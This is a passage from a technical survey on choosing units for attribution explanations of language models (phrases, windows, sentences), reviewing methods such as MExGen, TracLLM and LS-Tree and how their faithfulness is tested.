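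Prompts to chat models often mix sentences with code, tables, error messages and lists. A parser for English will usually return a tree for a block of code, but the tree's nodes need not match the functions and arguments. A programming-language parser handles the code but not the sentences around it. Parsing such a prompt therefore requires detecting each kind of content and having a tool for each. Even for plain prose, constituency parsers need hand-annotated constituency trees for training, and far fewer languages have these than have dependency treebanks. Splitting text into words can also be difficult, since Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, but windows of tokens require neither a parser nor word segmentation.

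A parser's words can also fail to match a model's tokens at an important point, such as a negation. English parsers commonly split "don't" into "do" and "n't", while a language model's tokenizer may split it into "don" and "'t". No set of tokens then corresponds exactly to "n't", so the explainer has to treat "don't" as one unit and can't score the negation separately.

Even a correct parse can provide awkward units. Many treebanks analyse a list such as "eggs, flour, butter, sugar and milk" as a single node with all the items directly below it, so there is no unit between one item and the whole list. Long lists also make Owen values slower to compute, because siblings are treated as players in a full Shapley game, and a node with ten children has 1,024 coalitions. Converting the list to a binary tree reduces the number of coalitions but creates groups, such as "eggs, flour", that have no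 grammatical basis.

The nodes of a constituency parse differ greatly in length. If a 20-word sentence starts with "She" as its subject, the first division is between one word and the other 19. Comparing their scores is not very informative, since masking 19 words removes nearly all the content. Dividing each score by the unit's length helps with ranking. An eight-word phrase with a score of 0.8 gets 0.1 per word and ranks below a single word with 0.3. But the divided score no longer measures what the phrase contributed as a whole.

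### Phrases with a length limit

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces MExGen, a framework designed to explain summaries and answers to questions. MExGen keeps grammatical units but limits their length and number. It uses spaCy to identify sentences and words and to produce a dependency parse. Each phrase can contain at most ten spaCy tokens, excluding punctuation.

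The splitting algorithm starts at the root of the dependency tree. A word below the root and everything that depends on it form a branch. If a branch fits within the limit, it becomes a phrase. Otherwise, the algorithm splits it the same way. The root of each divided branch becomes a phrase by itself. If other words interrupt a branch, the algorithm treats each unbroken part as a separate branch.

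In "The critic liked the old film that her younger brother had recommended to everyone", the root is "liked". The branch "the critic" is short enough to keep whole. The branch under "film" has 11 words, so the algorithm divides it into "the", "old", "film" and the eight-word clause starting with "that".

A second pass merges pieces that have become too small. It joins the parts of noun chunks, which restores "the old film". It can also join a preposition to the phrase that depends on it, or "and" to one of the items it connects. Other single words that have phrases below them can join a neighbouring phrase that has none, so "liked" can join "the critic". The result is "the critic liked", "the old film" and "that her younger brother had recommended to everyone".

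The pieces have manageable lengths, but "the critic liked" is not a constituent, and the constituent "the old film that her younger brother had recommended to everyone" is not one of the pieces. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention constituency parsing as an alternative, but they see a possible advantage in dependency parsing because each phrase can take the grammatical label of its main word, which an explainer could use to treat phrases differently.

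MExGen saves most of its model runs by dividing only part of the text. It scores whole sentences first, rescales the scores to between −1 and 1, and selects the sentences whose scores exceed a threshold in absolute value. In the summarisation experiments, the threshold was between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the model and scoring method, and MExGen divided at most three sentences into phrases. For questions about a paragraph, it divided only the top-scoring sentence into words. The other sentences stayed whole, so the final explanation mixes units of different sizes.

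Suppose a document has 20 sentences of 20 words each, and the top three sentences contain four phrases each. The first round scores the 20 sentences. The second splits the top three into 12 phrases and keeps the other 17 sentences whole, which makes 29 units. C-LIME, one of MExGen's scoring methods, fits a linear model to ten runs per unit, so the two rounds would take 200 and 290 runs. Scoring all 400 words at the same rate would take 4,000.

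Selecting sentences by their total score can also miss phrases whose effects cancel out. If one phrase in a sentence scores 2 and another scores −2, the sentence may score close to zero and never be divided. A method that began with words or phrases would find both.

MExGen can also use L-SHAP, a variant of L-Shapley. The original L-Shapley, by Chen, Song and colleagues, masks everything outside the small coalition being tested, whereas L-SHAP starts from the full text and masks only a few neighbouring units. In "not very good", with one neighbour on each side, L-Shapley never tests "good" together with "not" and gives "good" a score of 2.5. L-SHAP leaves "not" in place, and both of the changes it measures for "good" are −1. L-SHAP also leaves most of a longer prompt intact, so the model receives less broken text.

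The newest models tested were from the Flan family and had up to 20 billion parameters. MExGen gave better perturbation curves than PartitionSHAP overall, but the two methods differ in their scoring algorithms as well as their units.

### Sentences and passages in long prompts

Recent methods for long prompts mostly start with units larger than a phrase. Several resemble the earlier *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023), which scores documents first, then sentences within the highest-scoring documents, then words within the highest-scoring sentences. Enouen and colleagues want trees in which a node can have many children, as a document has many sentences, and criticise earlier hierarchical methods for allowing only two. This hierarchical scoring, together with faster ways of running the model, reduced the time for document scores to seconds, although token scores still took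 minutes.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences, paragraphs or fixed-length passages as units, depending on the application. To find the K units that contributed most to an answer, it divides the text into 2K groups, scores them, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats the scoring and splitting until every remaining group is a single unit. With 200 passages and K = 5, the search takes at most six rounds of ten groups.

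One use of TracLLM is to find text that an attacker has planted in a chatbot's sources. The boundaries inside a sentence hardly matter for this task, because an investigator needs to know which passage to remove. On one set of questions, TracLLM identified 89 per cent of the malicious texts that an attack called PoisonedRAG had inserted. The tests covered six language models, including Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

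Researchers often say they choose sentences to reduce computation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, which tests Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, defines its method for tokens but follows earlier work in explaining whole sentences for this reason. The choice is practical and doesn't imply that the models process text sentence by sentence.

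*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* also argues for sentences on the basis of meaning, describing a sentence as the smallest complete proposition and a token as ambiguous outside a sentence. But "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" contains two complete propositions, and a constituency parse has a node for each. The argument therefore supports clauses at least as well as sentences. Sentences are easier to find, however, and the method uses spaCy to separate them. It then trains a small network to select the prompt sentences that influenced a chosen part of the answer, so explaining a new answer requires no further runs of the language model.

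If a prompt is one long instruction in a single sentence, sentence-level attribution gives that sentence all the credit, and the user still doesn't know which condition in it mattered. An answer may also depend on several sentences together. Wang and colleagues give the example of "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie", which support an answer only in combination. Averaging over all contexts dilutes each sentence's contribution, so TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20 per cent.

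### Spans chosen for a question

A user with a specific question can choose units that no general rule would produce. Captum, an open-source explanation library, and CafGa, a tool by Boyle and colleagues, both let users define units by hand. If the tool allows units with gaps, a user can split "not very good" into "not … good" and "very", which neither a standard parse nor a window can do.

Users who choose their own spans may find only what they already suspect, or hide an error by grouping words that read as one idea, such as "terribly charismatic" in the example from Du and colleagues. They can also try several groupings and keep the one that best supports the explanation they favour. Choosing the spans before seeing any scores reduces that risk, and so does reporting word scores beside the group scores.

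Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the quantity to be explained, what stays fixed, the output in question, how the model generates it, and which features can receive scores. For example, when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the French words already written help predict "noir". If only the prompt can receive scores, most of the credit goes to "black".

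In a test of OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions, the model's own earlier output received 29 per cent of the attribution when it was eligible for attribution, and the question received 25 per cent. Nguyen warns against concluding from such a result that the prompt mattered little, because the scores measure only contributions to the next token.

The same problem arises with phrases in a short review. In the model that reverses "very good", the phrase gets a score of −1 if "not" stays fixed, but its Shapley value is 1 if the explainer can remove both units. Both scores are correct, and the phrase has the same boundaries in both cases.

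Nguyen's rule for testing faithfulness follows from this. A test should remove only the features that were eligible for scores, leave the fixed parts unchanged, and measure the quantity that the scores were meant to explain. For a generated answer, the test should measure how likely the original answer remains, because generating a new one would measure something different. A fair comparison between parse phrases and windows must keep all these choices the same and change only the unit boundaries.

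## Do language models combine words along constituent boundaries?

If a model combined words only inside phrases, phrases would be ideal units for explaining it. Each phrase would change the output by the same amount whatever else was present, so its leave-one-out difference, Shapley value and Banzhaf value would all be equal. No good sentiment model can work quite like this, because "not" has to change the effect of "very good" from outside that phrase. A weaker, more realistic condition is that words in the same small constituent interact more strongly than equally distant words in different phrases. If a model fails even that condition, the parse doesn't describe how the model combines words.

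### Interactions and syntactic distance

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured interactions inside an LSTM that predicts the next word. They used contextual decomposition, the method that ACD builds on. With h_A as the part of the hidden state that comes from word or group A, they define the interdependence of A and B as

$$DI(A,B)=\frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B}-(h_A+h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

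This is zero when the two contributions simply add up. To illustrate the formula, the outputs of the invented model that reverses "very good" can stand in for hidden states. "Very" and "good" score |3 − 2| / 3 = 0.33, "not" and "good" score |−2 − 1| / 2 = 1.5, and "not" and "very" score 0.

Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and ran it on English sentences with dependency parses. They counted the links between pairs of words in each parse. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". Words close together in a sentence interact more regardless of how they are linked, so they compared only pairs the same number of words apart. They also separated open word classes, such as nouns, from closed ones, such as determiners. Within these groups, interdependence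 broadly fell as the number of links grew, most clearly for words further apart in the sentence.

The result ties the LSTM's interactions to grammar, but not specifically to constituent boundaries. In "The critic liked the old film", the dependency parse predicts a stronger interaction between "critic" and "liked", which are one link apart, than between "liked" and "the", which are two links apart, through "film". A constituency parse predicts the reverse, because the main boundary of the sentence falls between "critic" and "liked", while "liked" and "the" are in the same verb phrase. The result is an average over many pairs, so it doesn't show which prediction holds where the two parses disagree.

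The invented model has the same ambiguity. In a dependency parse that attaches both "not" and "very" to "good", the only pair without a direct link is "not" and "very", which is also the pair with no interaction. In the constituency parse, "not" is equally distant from "very" and "good".

Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that the part of the hidden state their measure assigns to a word can change with the words around it, which is the weakness that Jin and colleagues criticised in ACD.

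A second set of experiments used artificial sequences to study how an LSTM learns links across a phrase, as when "either" predicts "or" in "Either Socrates is mortal or not". The LSTM learned such a link faster when the symbols in between formed a familiar sequence, but it then predicted the closing symbol poorly after an unfamiliar one. Saphra and Lopez connect this failure to high interdependence between the opening symbol and the familiar sequence, which means the network didn't keep the sequence separate from the symbols around it.

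### Trees extracted from models

Another approach is to build a tree from a model's internal values and compare it with a linguist's. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, did this mainly with attention, the weights that determine how much a transformer draws on each word when it updates another. They assumed that two neighbouring words belong together if their attention is spread similarly over the sentence. Their algorithm splits the sentence between the two neighbours that differ most, then repeats this within each piece. If the five gaps in "The critic liked the old film" had differences of 1, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the first split would come after "critic" and the second after "liked", as in the sentence's parse.

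Two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet were tested on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, which has hand-annotated parse trees. The F1 score in the table combines the share of extracted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that were found. The other columns give the percentage of each kind of phrase that the extracted trees recovered.

| Source of the trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Adverb phrases |
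|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 18.1 | 23 | 12 | 28 |
| Right-branching trees | 39.4 | 24 | 71 | 38 |
| Untrained XLNet-base, attention | 20.1 | 25 | 14 | 26 |
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42 | 28 | 63 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 | 51 | 21 | 44 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 56 | 26 | 68 |
| XLNet-base with a right-branching bias | 48.3 | 53 | 50 | 74 |

All eight trained models scored well above the random trees and the untrained network, so training on text produces phrase-like patterns. The right-branching trees are a harder baseline. They ignore the words and always split the first word from the rest. For the sample sentence, the right-branching tree includes "liked the old film" and "the old film" but misses "the critic". Only XLNet-base beat this baseline, by 0.7 points, and GPT-2 medium tied with it. On sentences from MNLI, a dataset for testing inference, the right-branching trees scored above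 50, while XLNet-base scored 39.3.

The overall score doesn't show that results varied by phrase type, which matters for attribution. The models found noun phrases and adverb phrases far more often than the right-branching rule did, but they missed most verb phrases. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method works best on small, low-level phrases. This suggests that "the old film" is more likely to be a natural unit for these models than "liked the old film".

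Even that claim applies only to part of each network. Kim and colleagues used annotated validation sentences to select the best layer, attention pattern and distance measure, choosing among 348 combinations for a base-size model. The rest of the network could group words quite differently, even if attention in one layer follows phrases.

Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, built trees from how words contribute to a prediction, which is closer to what an attribution score measures. They trained LSTMs to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative and applied a simplified version of ACD. They compared the resulting trees with the Stanford parser's trees using the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes the two trees share divided by the number of distinct nodes across both.

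| Trees | Overlap with parser's trees | Overlap with left-branching trees | Overlap with right-branching trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.6 | 29.3 | 29.2 |
| LSTM with 50 hidden units | 29.7 | 36.9 | 25.7 |
| LSTM with 500 hidden units | 30.2 | 33.7 | 32.5 |

The LSTMs' trees were only two or three points closer to the parser's than random trees were. Both sets resembled left-branching trees more than they resembled the parser's. The comparison omits the overlap between right-branching trees and the parser's, which was the hardest baseline to beat in the attention study.

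ACD may be part of the cause, because a tree that grows outwards from "terrible" will group that word's neighbours first, wherever the phrase boundaries are. Zhang and Nie also trained new networks to compute sentiment along ACD's trees. The best one classified 63.3 per cent of sentences correctly, compared with 78.1 per cent for networks built on the parser's trees and at least 82.2 per cent for the original LSTMs. They infer that ACD's trees are not equivalent to the LSTM's real computation. However, the networks on ACD's trees also learned from ACD's phrase scores as intermediate labels, and poor labels could have lowered their accuracy as much as poor trees could.

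### A deletion task for people and chat models

*Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models* (Liu et al., 2025) looked for phrases in behaviour, a method that also works on models whose internals are private. Participants saw one example of a shortened sentence and had to shorten another sentence in the same way. If the example turned "The critic liked the old film" into "The critic liked", and the new sentence was "She read the letter aloud", a participant who inferred that a noun phrase had to go would answer "She read aloud". A participant who removed the last three words would answer "She read", deleting "the letter aloud", which is not a constituent.

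Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) describes tests in which both ChatGPT and 372 people tended to delete constituents. The participants included native speakers of Chinese and English and people who spoke both. In English sentences where a prepositional phrase could attach in two places, ChatGPT deleted a constituent in 99 per cent of tests and native speakers in 95 per cent. The rates were lower where a clause could modify either of two nouns, at 66 per cent for ChatGPT and 76 per cent for native speakers. On a dataset with many kinds of constituent, the results for GPT-4, Claude-3, Gemini-1 and Llama-3 were broadly similar to ChatGPT's.

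The words deleted in every example formed a constituent, so a participant might have succeeded by copying the position or kind of words deleted. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small GPT-2 network that had not been trained on ordinary text but received word vectors and word positions. After one training example, it deleted constituents no more often than chance. On the first dataset, it needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT and about 500 to match people. On the dataset with many kinds of constituent, it needed about 100 to match ChatGPT and about 3,000 to match people.

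They also tested which properties of the deleted strings best distinguished them from random strings. Whether the string was a constituent was the best single property, ahead of its length or position, except for ChatGPT in Chinese, where two measures based on dependency parses did about as well. Combining all the properties worked better still. These results support tree structure over word order, but give constituency parses only a limited advantage over dependency parses.

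ChatGPT's training data might have included the treebank sentences, so the researchers wrote grammatical but nonsensical sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval". ChatGPT still deleted constituents much more often than chance, so its preference for constituents doesn't require a sensible or familiar sentence.

Other results fit a constituency parse less well. In sentences with a verb, a preposition and a noun phrase, people and ChatGPT could delete the noun phrase alone or the preposition with it. Both were more likely to keep the preposition when it commonly goes with the verb, as "at" does with "look". A standard parse of "looked at the film" groups "at" with "the film", so it has no node for "looked at", the pair that both tended to keep together.

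Another mismatch is that ChatGPT's deletions in the ambiguous sentences didn't follow the structure that fitted the meaning, which is the one a good parser should return. In "The chef cut the cake with a cherry", "the cake with a cherry" is a sensible constituent. If "knife" replaces "cherry", the matching string no longer is one, because "with a knife" describes the cutting. Fluent non-native speakers deleted such strings more often when they made sense as a constituent. Native speakers showed no reliable difference, and ChatGPT deleted them slightly more often when they didn't make sense as one.

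A reader's comment on Language Log raises the more general doubt that a model could pick out the most cohesive chunk without representing a whole tree, since constituents tend to be coherent in meaning and their words often occur together. The comment adds that the nonsense sentences don't rule this out, and the result for verbs and prepositions suggests that such cohesion does have some influence. The difference may not matter much for an explainer that scores a single row of phrases, because a cohesive chunk is a reasonable unit whatever made it cohesive. But a hierarchical explanation also depends on the model combining the chunks in the order that the tree gives.

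Liu and colleagues reconstructed whole trees by pairing each test sentence with many different examples and collecting the deleted strings. They used 60 sentences for ChatGPT and 12 for people. For the non-native English speakers, the reconstructed trees accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the deletions, significantly more than chance. But these strings come from many separate trials, and they could fit together into one tree even if the model never represented them all at once.

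ChatGPT was also asked to write out parses directly. Its parsing accuracy on a sentence was only weakly related to how closely its deletions matched the treebank's tree for that sentence. The tree a chat model writes on request is therefore an unreliable guide to the word groups that influence its other behaviour.

The models in this study are now several generations old, and evidence from other constructions gives less support for tree structure. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* tested three GPT-style models on sentences where a word such as "who" belongs with a much later verb. People process that verb more easily when a clause boundary lies on the way, as in "the manager who the critic claimed that the film had pleased", than when a noun phrase does, as in "the critic's claim about the film". The paper reports that the models did not show this advantage,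 and attributes their behaviour to shallow statistical cues. So a model can prefer to delete whole phrases and still lack a human-like response to the structure between distant words.

### Agreement between words in different phrases

Some grammatical links join words that don't form a constituent together. In "The keys to the cabinet are old", the verb is plural because it agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". The smallest constituent containing both "keys" and "are" is the whole sentence. A model that handles this agreement correctly is sensitive to grammar, yet its strongest interaction, between "keys" and "are", crosses the boundary between the subject and the verb phrase.

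A hypothetical grammar checker illustrates the effect on the scores. It outputs 1 when both "keys" and "are" are present and 0 otherwise. The input sentence is parsed as [[[the keys] [to [the cabinet]]] [are old]].

| Word | Shapley value | LS-Tree score |
|---|---|---|
| the (before "keys") | 0 | 0.07 |
| keys | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| to | 0 | 0.07 |
| the (before "cabinet") | 0 | 0.02 |
| cabinet | 0 | 0.02 |
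| are | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| old | 0 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values identify the two words that matter. The only tree node with a non-zero output is the whole sentence, so LS-Tree spreads the credit over every word. "Old" gets as much as "are", and before rounding "to" gets slightly more than "keys". LS-Tree's interaction scores correctly place the joint effect at the top of the tree, but they can't identify the pair. A Shapley calculation with the subject and predicate as players gives each phrase 0.5, which is accurate but doesn't identify the pair either.

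Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, studied subject-verb agreement in an LSTM trained on English Wikipedia. The model read the start of a sentence, and Hao checked whether it gave the correct form of the next verb a higher score than the incorrect form. Hao then explained the difference between the two scores with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the network and divides each sum among its inputs according to how much each contributed. The last two columns of the table show how often each noun had the largest attribution score of any word, ignoring signs.

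| Example | Correct verb form (%) | Subject noun scored highest (%) | Other noun scored highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100 | 65 | – |
| The customer that hates the dancer laughs | 87 | 46 | 21 |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84 | 32 | 28 |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69 | 16 | 22 |

Across ten sentence types, the model was more accurate when the subject noun more often had the highest score, with a correlation of 0.65. Hao concludes that the LSTM matches verbs with their subjects instead of relying on accidental patterns in its training data. Results for individual sentence types support this less clearly. After "in front of the ministers", the model chose the right verb form 84 per cent of the time, but the subject had the highest score in only about a third of cases.

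One reason is that "the" often scored as high as the nouns, although it has the same form in the singular and the plural. Determiner and noun scores had a strong negative correlation (−0.73), so they tended to offset each other, and Hao therefore also considers their combined score. A small noun phrase such as "the surgeon" may be a better unit here than either of its words, even though agreement links the phrase to a verb outside it. Agreement is a problem for explanations that look for every interaction inside a phrase, but it doesn't rule out scoring noun phrases as units.

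### From representing phrases to using them

Information about phrases can be present in a network without affecting the output that someone wants to explain. Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe on annotated trees to predict phrase structure from XLNet's internal values. The probe reached an F1 score of 65.1 on the best layer of the trained model. On an untrained XLNet, a probe trained the same way scored 41.2, which is higher than the right-branching trees and about twice the 20.1 obtained from the untrained network's attention without a probe. Much of a probe's score may therefore come from its own training, and the rest shows only that the information is available in the network.

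A tree extracted from a model's representations can describe them accurately and still be irrelevant to a particular output. Suppose a sentiment classifier represents every phrase in "The critic liked the old film" correctly but bases its label on "liked" alone. The extracted tree would match the parse, but every interaction in the prediction would be zero. Scoring "the old film" as one unit would therefore be harmless, as would splitting it into "the old" and "film".

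The deletion task comes closer to showing that models use constituents, because the model's output is its choice of words to delete. But the task is to remove part of a sentence, and a phrase is an obvious part to choose. A model that relies on phrases in this task may still answer a question about a contract by matching a few key terms. LS-Tree's results on "but" and "not" concern real sentiment predictions, though they cover only nodes of the parse. Methods that aren't limited to those nodes have found groups of words that cross phrase boundaries, such as "never fails" and the four words from the trolley problem.

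A direct test would measure how words interact in their effect on the prediction, both within constituents and across their boundaries. It would compare pairs of words that are equally far apart and belong to similar word classes, as Saphra and Lopez did with dependency links. Pairs such as "critic liked" and "liked the", on which constituency and dependency parses disagree, would be especially informative. SPEX or ProxySPEX, with words as the units, could measure these interactions in a current chat model, since both need only the model's outputs. The test would have to be repeated for each kind of task, because a model that groups words by phrase when it judges sentiment may not do so when it chooses a verb form.

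## Are constituent scores more faithful than word or window scores?

An explainer could score phrases badly even if the model combines words phrase by phrase, so researchers also test the scores themselves, usually with perturbation curves. If they remove the highest-scoring parts first, a steep early fall in the output shows that the explanation picked out parts the model depends on. They can also add those parts first to an empty text, in which case the output recovers quickly if the explanation is good.

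These curves work well for comparing two sets of word scores. Comparing words with phrases is harder, because removing one phrase removes several words.

### Counting words instead of units

Suppose a classifier scores the sentence "The critic thought the old film was funny and warm" by adding 3 for "funny", 2 for "warm" and nothing for the other eight words, so the output is 5. One explanation scores each of the ten words separately. Another scores five units: "the critic", "thought", "the old film", "was" and "funny and warm". It gives 5 to "funny and warm" and 0 to the rest. Both explanations are exactly right because the classifier only adds up word values.

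If the curve plots the output against the number of units removed, phrases look more faithful than words, because removing the top phrase lowers the output by 5 and removing the top word lowers it by only 3. Words look more faithful if the curve plots the output against the number of words removed.

| Words removed | Fall in output when words get the scores | Fall in output when phrases get the scores |
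|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | – |
| 2 | 5 | – |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

With the word explanation, removing two words produces the full fall, while the phrase explanation takes three because "and" must be removed as well. With straight lines between the known points, the area under the curve over the first three words is 10.5 for the word explanation and 7.5 for the phrase explanation.

For CafGa, Boyle and colleagues plot the percentage of words removed, because plotting the percentage of groups would favour large groups. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also count tokens when they test MExGen, and they rank units by score per token, so the shorter of two units with the same score ranks first.

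Counting words removes the phrases' unearned advantage, but it also penalises a phrase for every irrelevant word it contains. That penalty is reasonable if a user wants to know which words drive the output, but less so if they want the smallest part of the sentence that makes sense alone. In both cases the curve partly measures the size of the units. In CafGa's restaurant example, the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96 when the user split the important sentences into shorter pieces. The user may have chosen the pieces well, but shorter pieces also tend to score better because they contain fewer irrelevant words.

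*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a related effect with tokens. Comprehensiveness (how far the prediction falls without the top-scoring tokens) and sufficiency (how well those tokens alone preserve it) both tended to rise as the selection grew, whichever attribution method supplied the scores, and even when the scores were random. The effect also depended on the dataset, and comprehensiveness changed less with the size of the selection in one with texts of about 365 tokens. The paper suggests that removing six tokens out of 300 may already take out everything relevant to the task. The same difference in unit size could therefore distort a comparison a lot on one dataset and very little on another.

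Larger units can also do better because they capture evidence that word scores miss. Suppose the classifier outputs 5 if the text contains "funny", "warm" or both, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 5, so each word gets a leave-one-out score of 0, no higher than "the". Removing the whole phrase "funny and warm" lowers the output to 0, so the phrase scores 5.

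But the Shapley values of "funny" and "warm" are 2.5 each, which puts both words at the top of the ranking. Removing both lowers the output by 5, and the area under the curve is 7.5, the same as for the phrases. The larger unit and the better scoring algorithm each make up for a weakness in the leave-one-out method, so an experiment that changes both at once can't show which of them improved the scores.

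### Does removing a phrase leave normal text?

Advocates of phrases also argue that phrase scores are more faithful because removing a phrase often leaves a grammatical sentence. Removing scattered words leaves strings such as "The thought old was and". Such text is rare in training data, so the model's output may reflect the damage to the sentence instead of the missing information. Both the attribution scores and the perturbation curve depend on these outputs.

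*Interactive Analysis of LLMs using Meaningful Counterfactuals* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct figures on grammaticality. Its tool, LLM Analyzer, shortens a sentence by dividing it into segments and removing some of them. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from each of five datasets and checked the shortened versions with LanguageTool, a grammar checker. They counted a shortened version as grammatical if it had no errors beyond those in the original.

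| Dataset | Domain | Shortened versions per sentence | Grammatical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medicine | 51 | 98.3 |
| BillSum | law | 59 | 97.2 |
| FiQA | finance | 46 | 95.9 |
| TinyTextbooks | education | 41 | 97.5 |
| MultiNews | news | 34 | 97.1 |

The average is 97.2 per cent. However, the algorithm builds these segments from a dependency parse, so they are not the nodes of a constituency parse. It sorts the links between words into removable and unremovable ones. An adjective can usually be removed but a subject can't, so the algorithm joins the subject to its verb. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", one segment is "The patient reports", which is not a constituent.

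The algorithm also rules out many combinations of deletions. If it removes "pain", for example, it must also remove "intense" and "in the neck". The high rate of grammatical sentences depends on these rules, so we can't infer from it how often sentences would stay grammatical if an explainer removed arbitrary nodes of a parse.

Removing a constituent does not always leave a well-formed sentence. In "She put the book on the table", "on the table" is a constituent, but removing it leaves "She put the book", which is incomplete because "put" requires a location. Removing "the book" also leaves an incomplete sentence, while removing "she" leaves a well-formed command. In "She said the critic liked the film", "she said" is not a constituent in a standard parse, yet removing it leaves a well-formed sentence. Removing the constituent "the critic liked the film" leaves only "She said".

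Many constituency parses don't mark whether the rest of the sentence requires the missing part, which is what matters. A rule based on dependency links can also miss this distinction. If the parser gives "on the table" in "put the book on the table" the same label as "on the train" in "read the book on the train", the rule will treat both phrases as removable, even though "put" requires one.

The rate of 97.2 per cent has other limits. Cheng and colleagues refined their rules on samples from MedQA, the dataset with the highest rate, although the other four have rates almost as high. They regard the rate as a lower bound, which would be correct if the checker's only mistakes were false alarms. But a checker can also miss an incomplete sentence such as "She put the book".

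The bigger problem is the lack of a baseline, because Cheng and colleagues did not report how often deleting random words or fixed windows would leave a grammatical sentence. They considered Polyjuice, which alters sentences with a fine-tuned GPT-2, but it needed more than an hour per sentence to produce a comparable number of versions. The revised version of their paper, *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, states that removing arbitrary words often takes the input outside the model's training distribution, but does not measure how often.

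Allowing only grammatical combinations can also distort the scores if the scoring algorithm doesn't account for how the segments depend on each other. In the original version of LLM Analyzer, a segment's score is the correlation between its presence and the output. Suppose that "pain" raises the output from 0 to 1 and "in the neck" has no effect. The rules allow the sentence with neither segment, with "pain", or with "pain in the neck", and the outputs are 0, 1 and 1. "In the neck" then gets a correlation of 0.5, because it appears only when "pain" does. The revised version uses KernelSHAP, which would correctly give "pain" a score of 1 and "in the neck" a score of 0.

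Researchers can also get fluent text without changing the units. The older method LIME deletes words, whereas *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model replace them with suitable ones. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful posts, LIME's ROC score was 0.336 and LIME-LLM's was 0.627. The paper attributes LIME's low score to deletions that make the text nonsensical. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the scores were 0.255 and 0.598. Deletion is especially unsuitable for that task because it can change whether the sentence is grammatical.

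These results suggest that broken text harms word scores, but an ROC score only measures how well a ranking separates words labelled as important from the rest, with 0.5 for a random ranking. It doesn't measure how the model responds when those words are removed. Fluency also can't fully explain the results. PartitionSHAP, which hides groups of tokens without rewriting anything, scored 0.521 and 0.544 on the same two tasks, while LLiMe, which paraphrases whole sentences fluently, scored 0.480 and 0.391.

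### Agreement with treebank ratings

Some phrase-scoring papers avoid deletion tests by using the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase in its parse trees as well as the whole sentences. These papers correlate an explainer's phrase scores with the human ratings. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, SOC beat ACD for BERT on this measure. Both methods scored the same phrases, so the difference came from the scoring algorithms, not the units.

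A high correlation shows that the explainer's scores match people's judgements, not that they are faithful to the model. For the LSTM that treated "terribly" as a negative word in "talented and terribly charismatic", a faithful explanation would show that negative effect, but annotators would probably rate the phrase as positive. Describing the classifier's mistake correctly would therefore lower the correlation. The correlation is a good guide to faithfulness only where the model uses the phrases in much the same way as people do.

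The annotators' ratings also differ from what an explanation of one prediction should measure, because annotators judged each phrase without the sentence around it. SOC averages a phrase's effect over many contexts, so it estimates something similar to those ratings. A method that measured the phrase's effect in one sentence could be more faithful to that prediction and still agree less with the ratings.

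The treebank has no ratings for spans that cross phrase boundaries, such as "film was funny", so researchers have nothing to compare the scores of these windows with. They can use the treebank to compare two algorithms that both score constituents, but not to compare constituents with windows.

Agreement between explainers has a similar weakness. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found the same pattern of agreement results for spans as for tokens, though it argues that comparing the phrases that attribution methods target can be fairer than comparing the exact tokens. For example, if one method highlights "old" and another highlights "film", they disagree about the token but agree about the phrase "the old film".

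Larger units also make chance agreement more likely. If a sentence has ten words grouped into five phrases, two methods that pick a top unit at random will agree one time in ten on words but one time in five on phrases. Even agreement well above chance wouldn't show that either method is faithful. The study notes that two methods which work differently but produce similar scores are probably about equally faithful, and both could be unfaithful.

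### Deletion tests of the published methods

Several methods in this debate have results from deletion tests, which come closer to measuring faithfulness, but few of those results are for phrase scores.

Chen, Zheng and Ji tested HEDGE by removing its top-scoring words, which evaluated only the scores of single words, at the bottom of the hierarchy. They tested the groups separately by scattering the words of an important span through the rest of the sentence and measuring the drop in the prediction. A large drop suggests that the prediction depended on those words being together. But the spans came from HEDGE itself, and neither test compared them with phrases from a parse. A good result is therefore evidence for HEDGE's way of scoring words and finding groups, but it doesn't show whether grammatical boundaries are useful.

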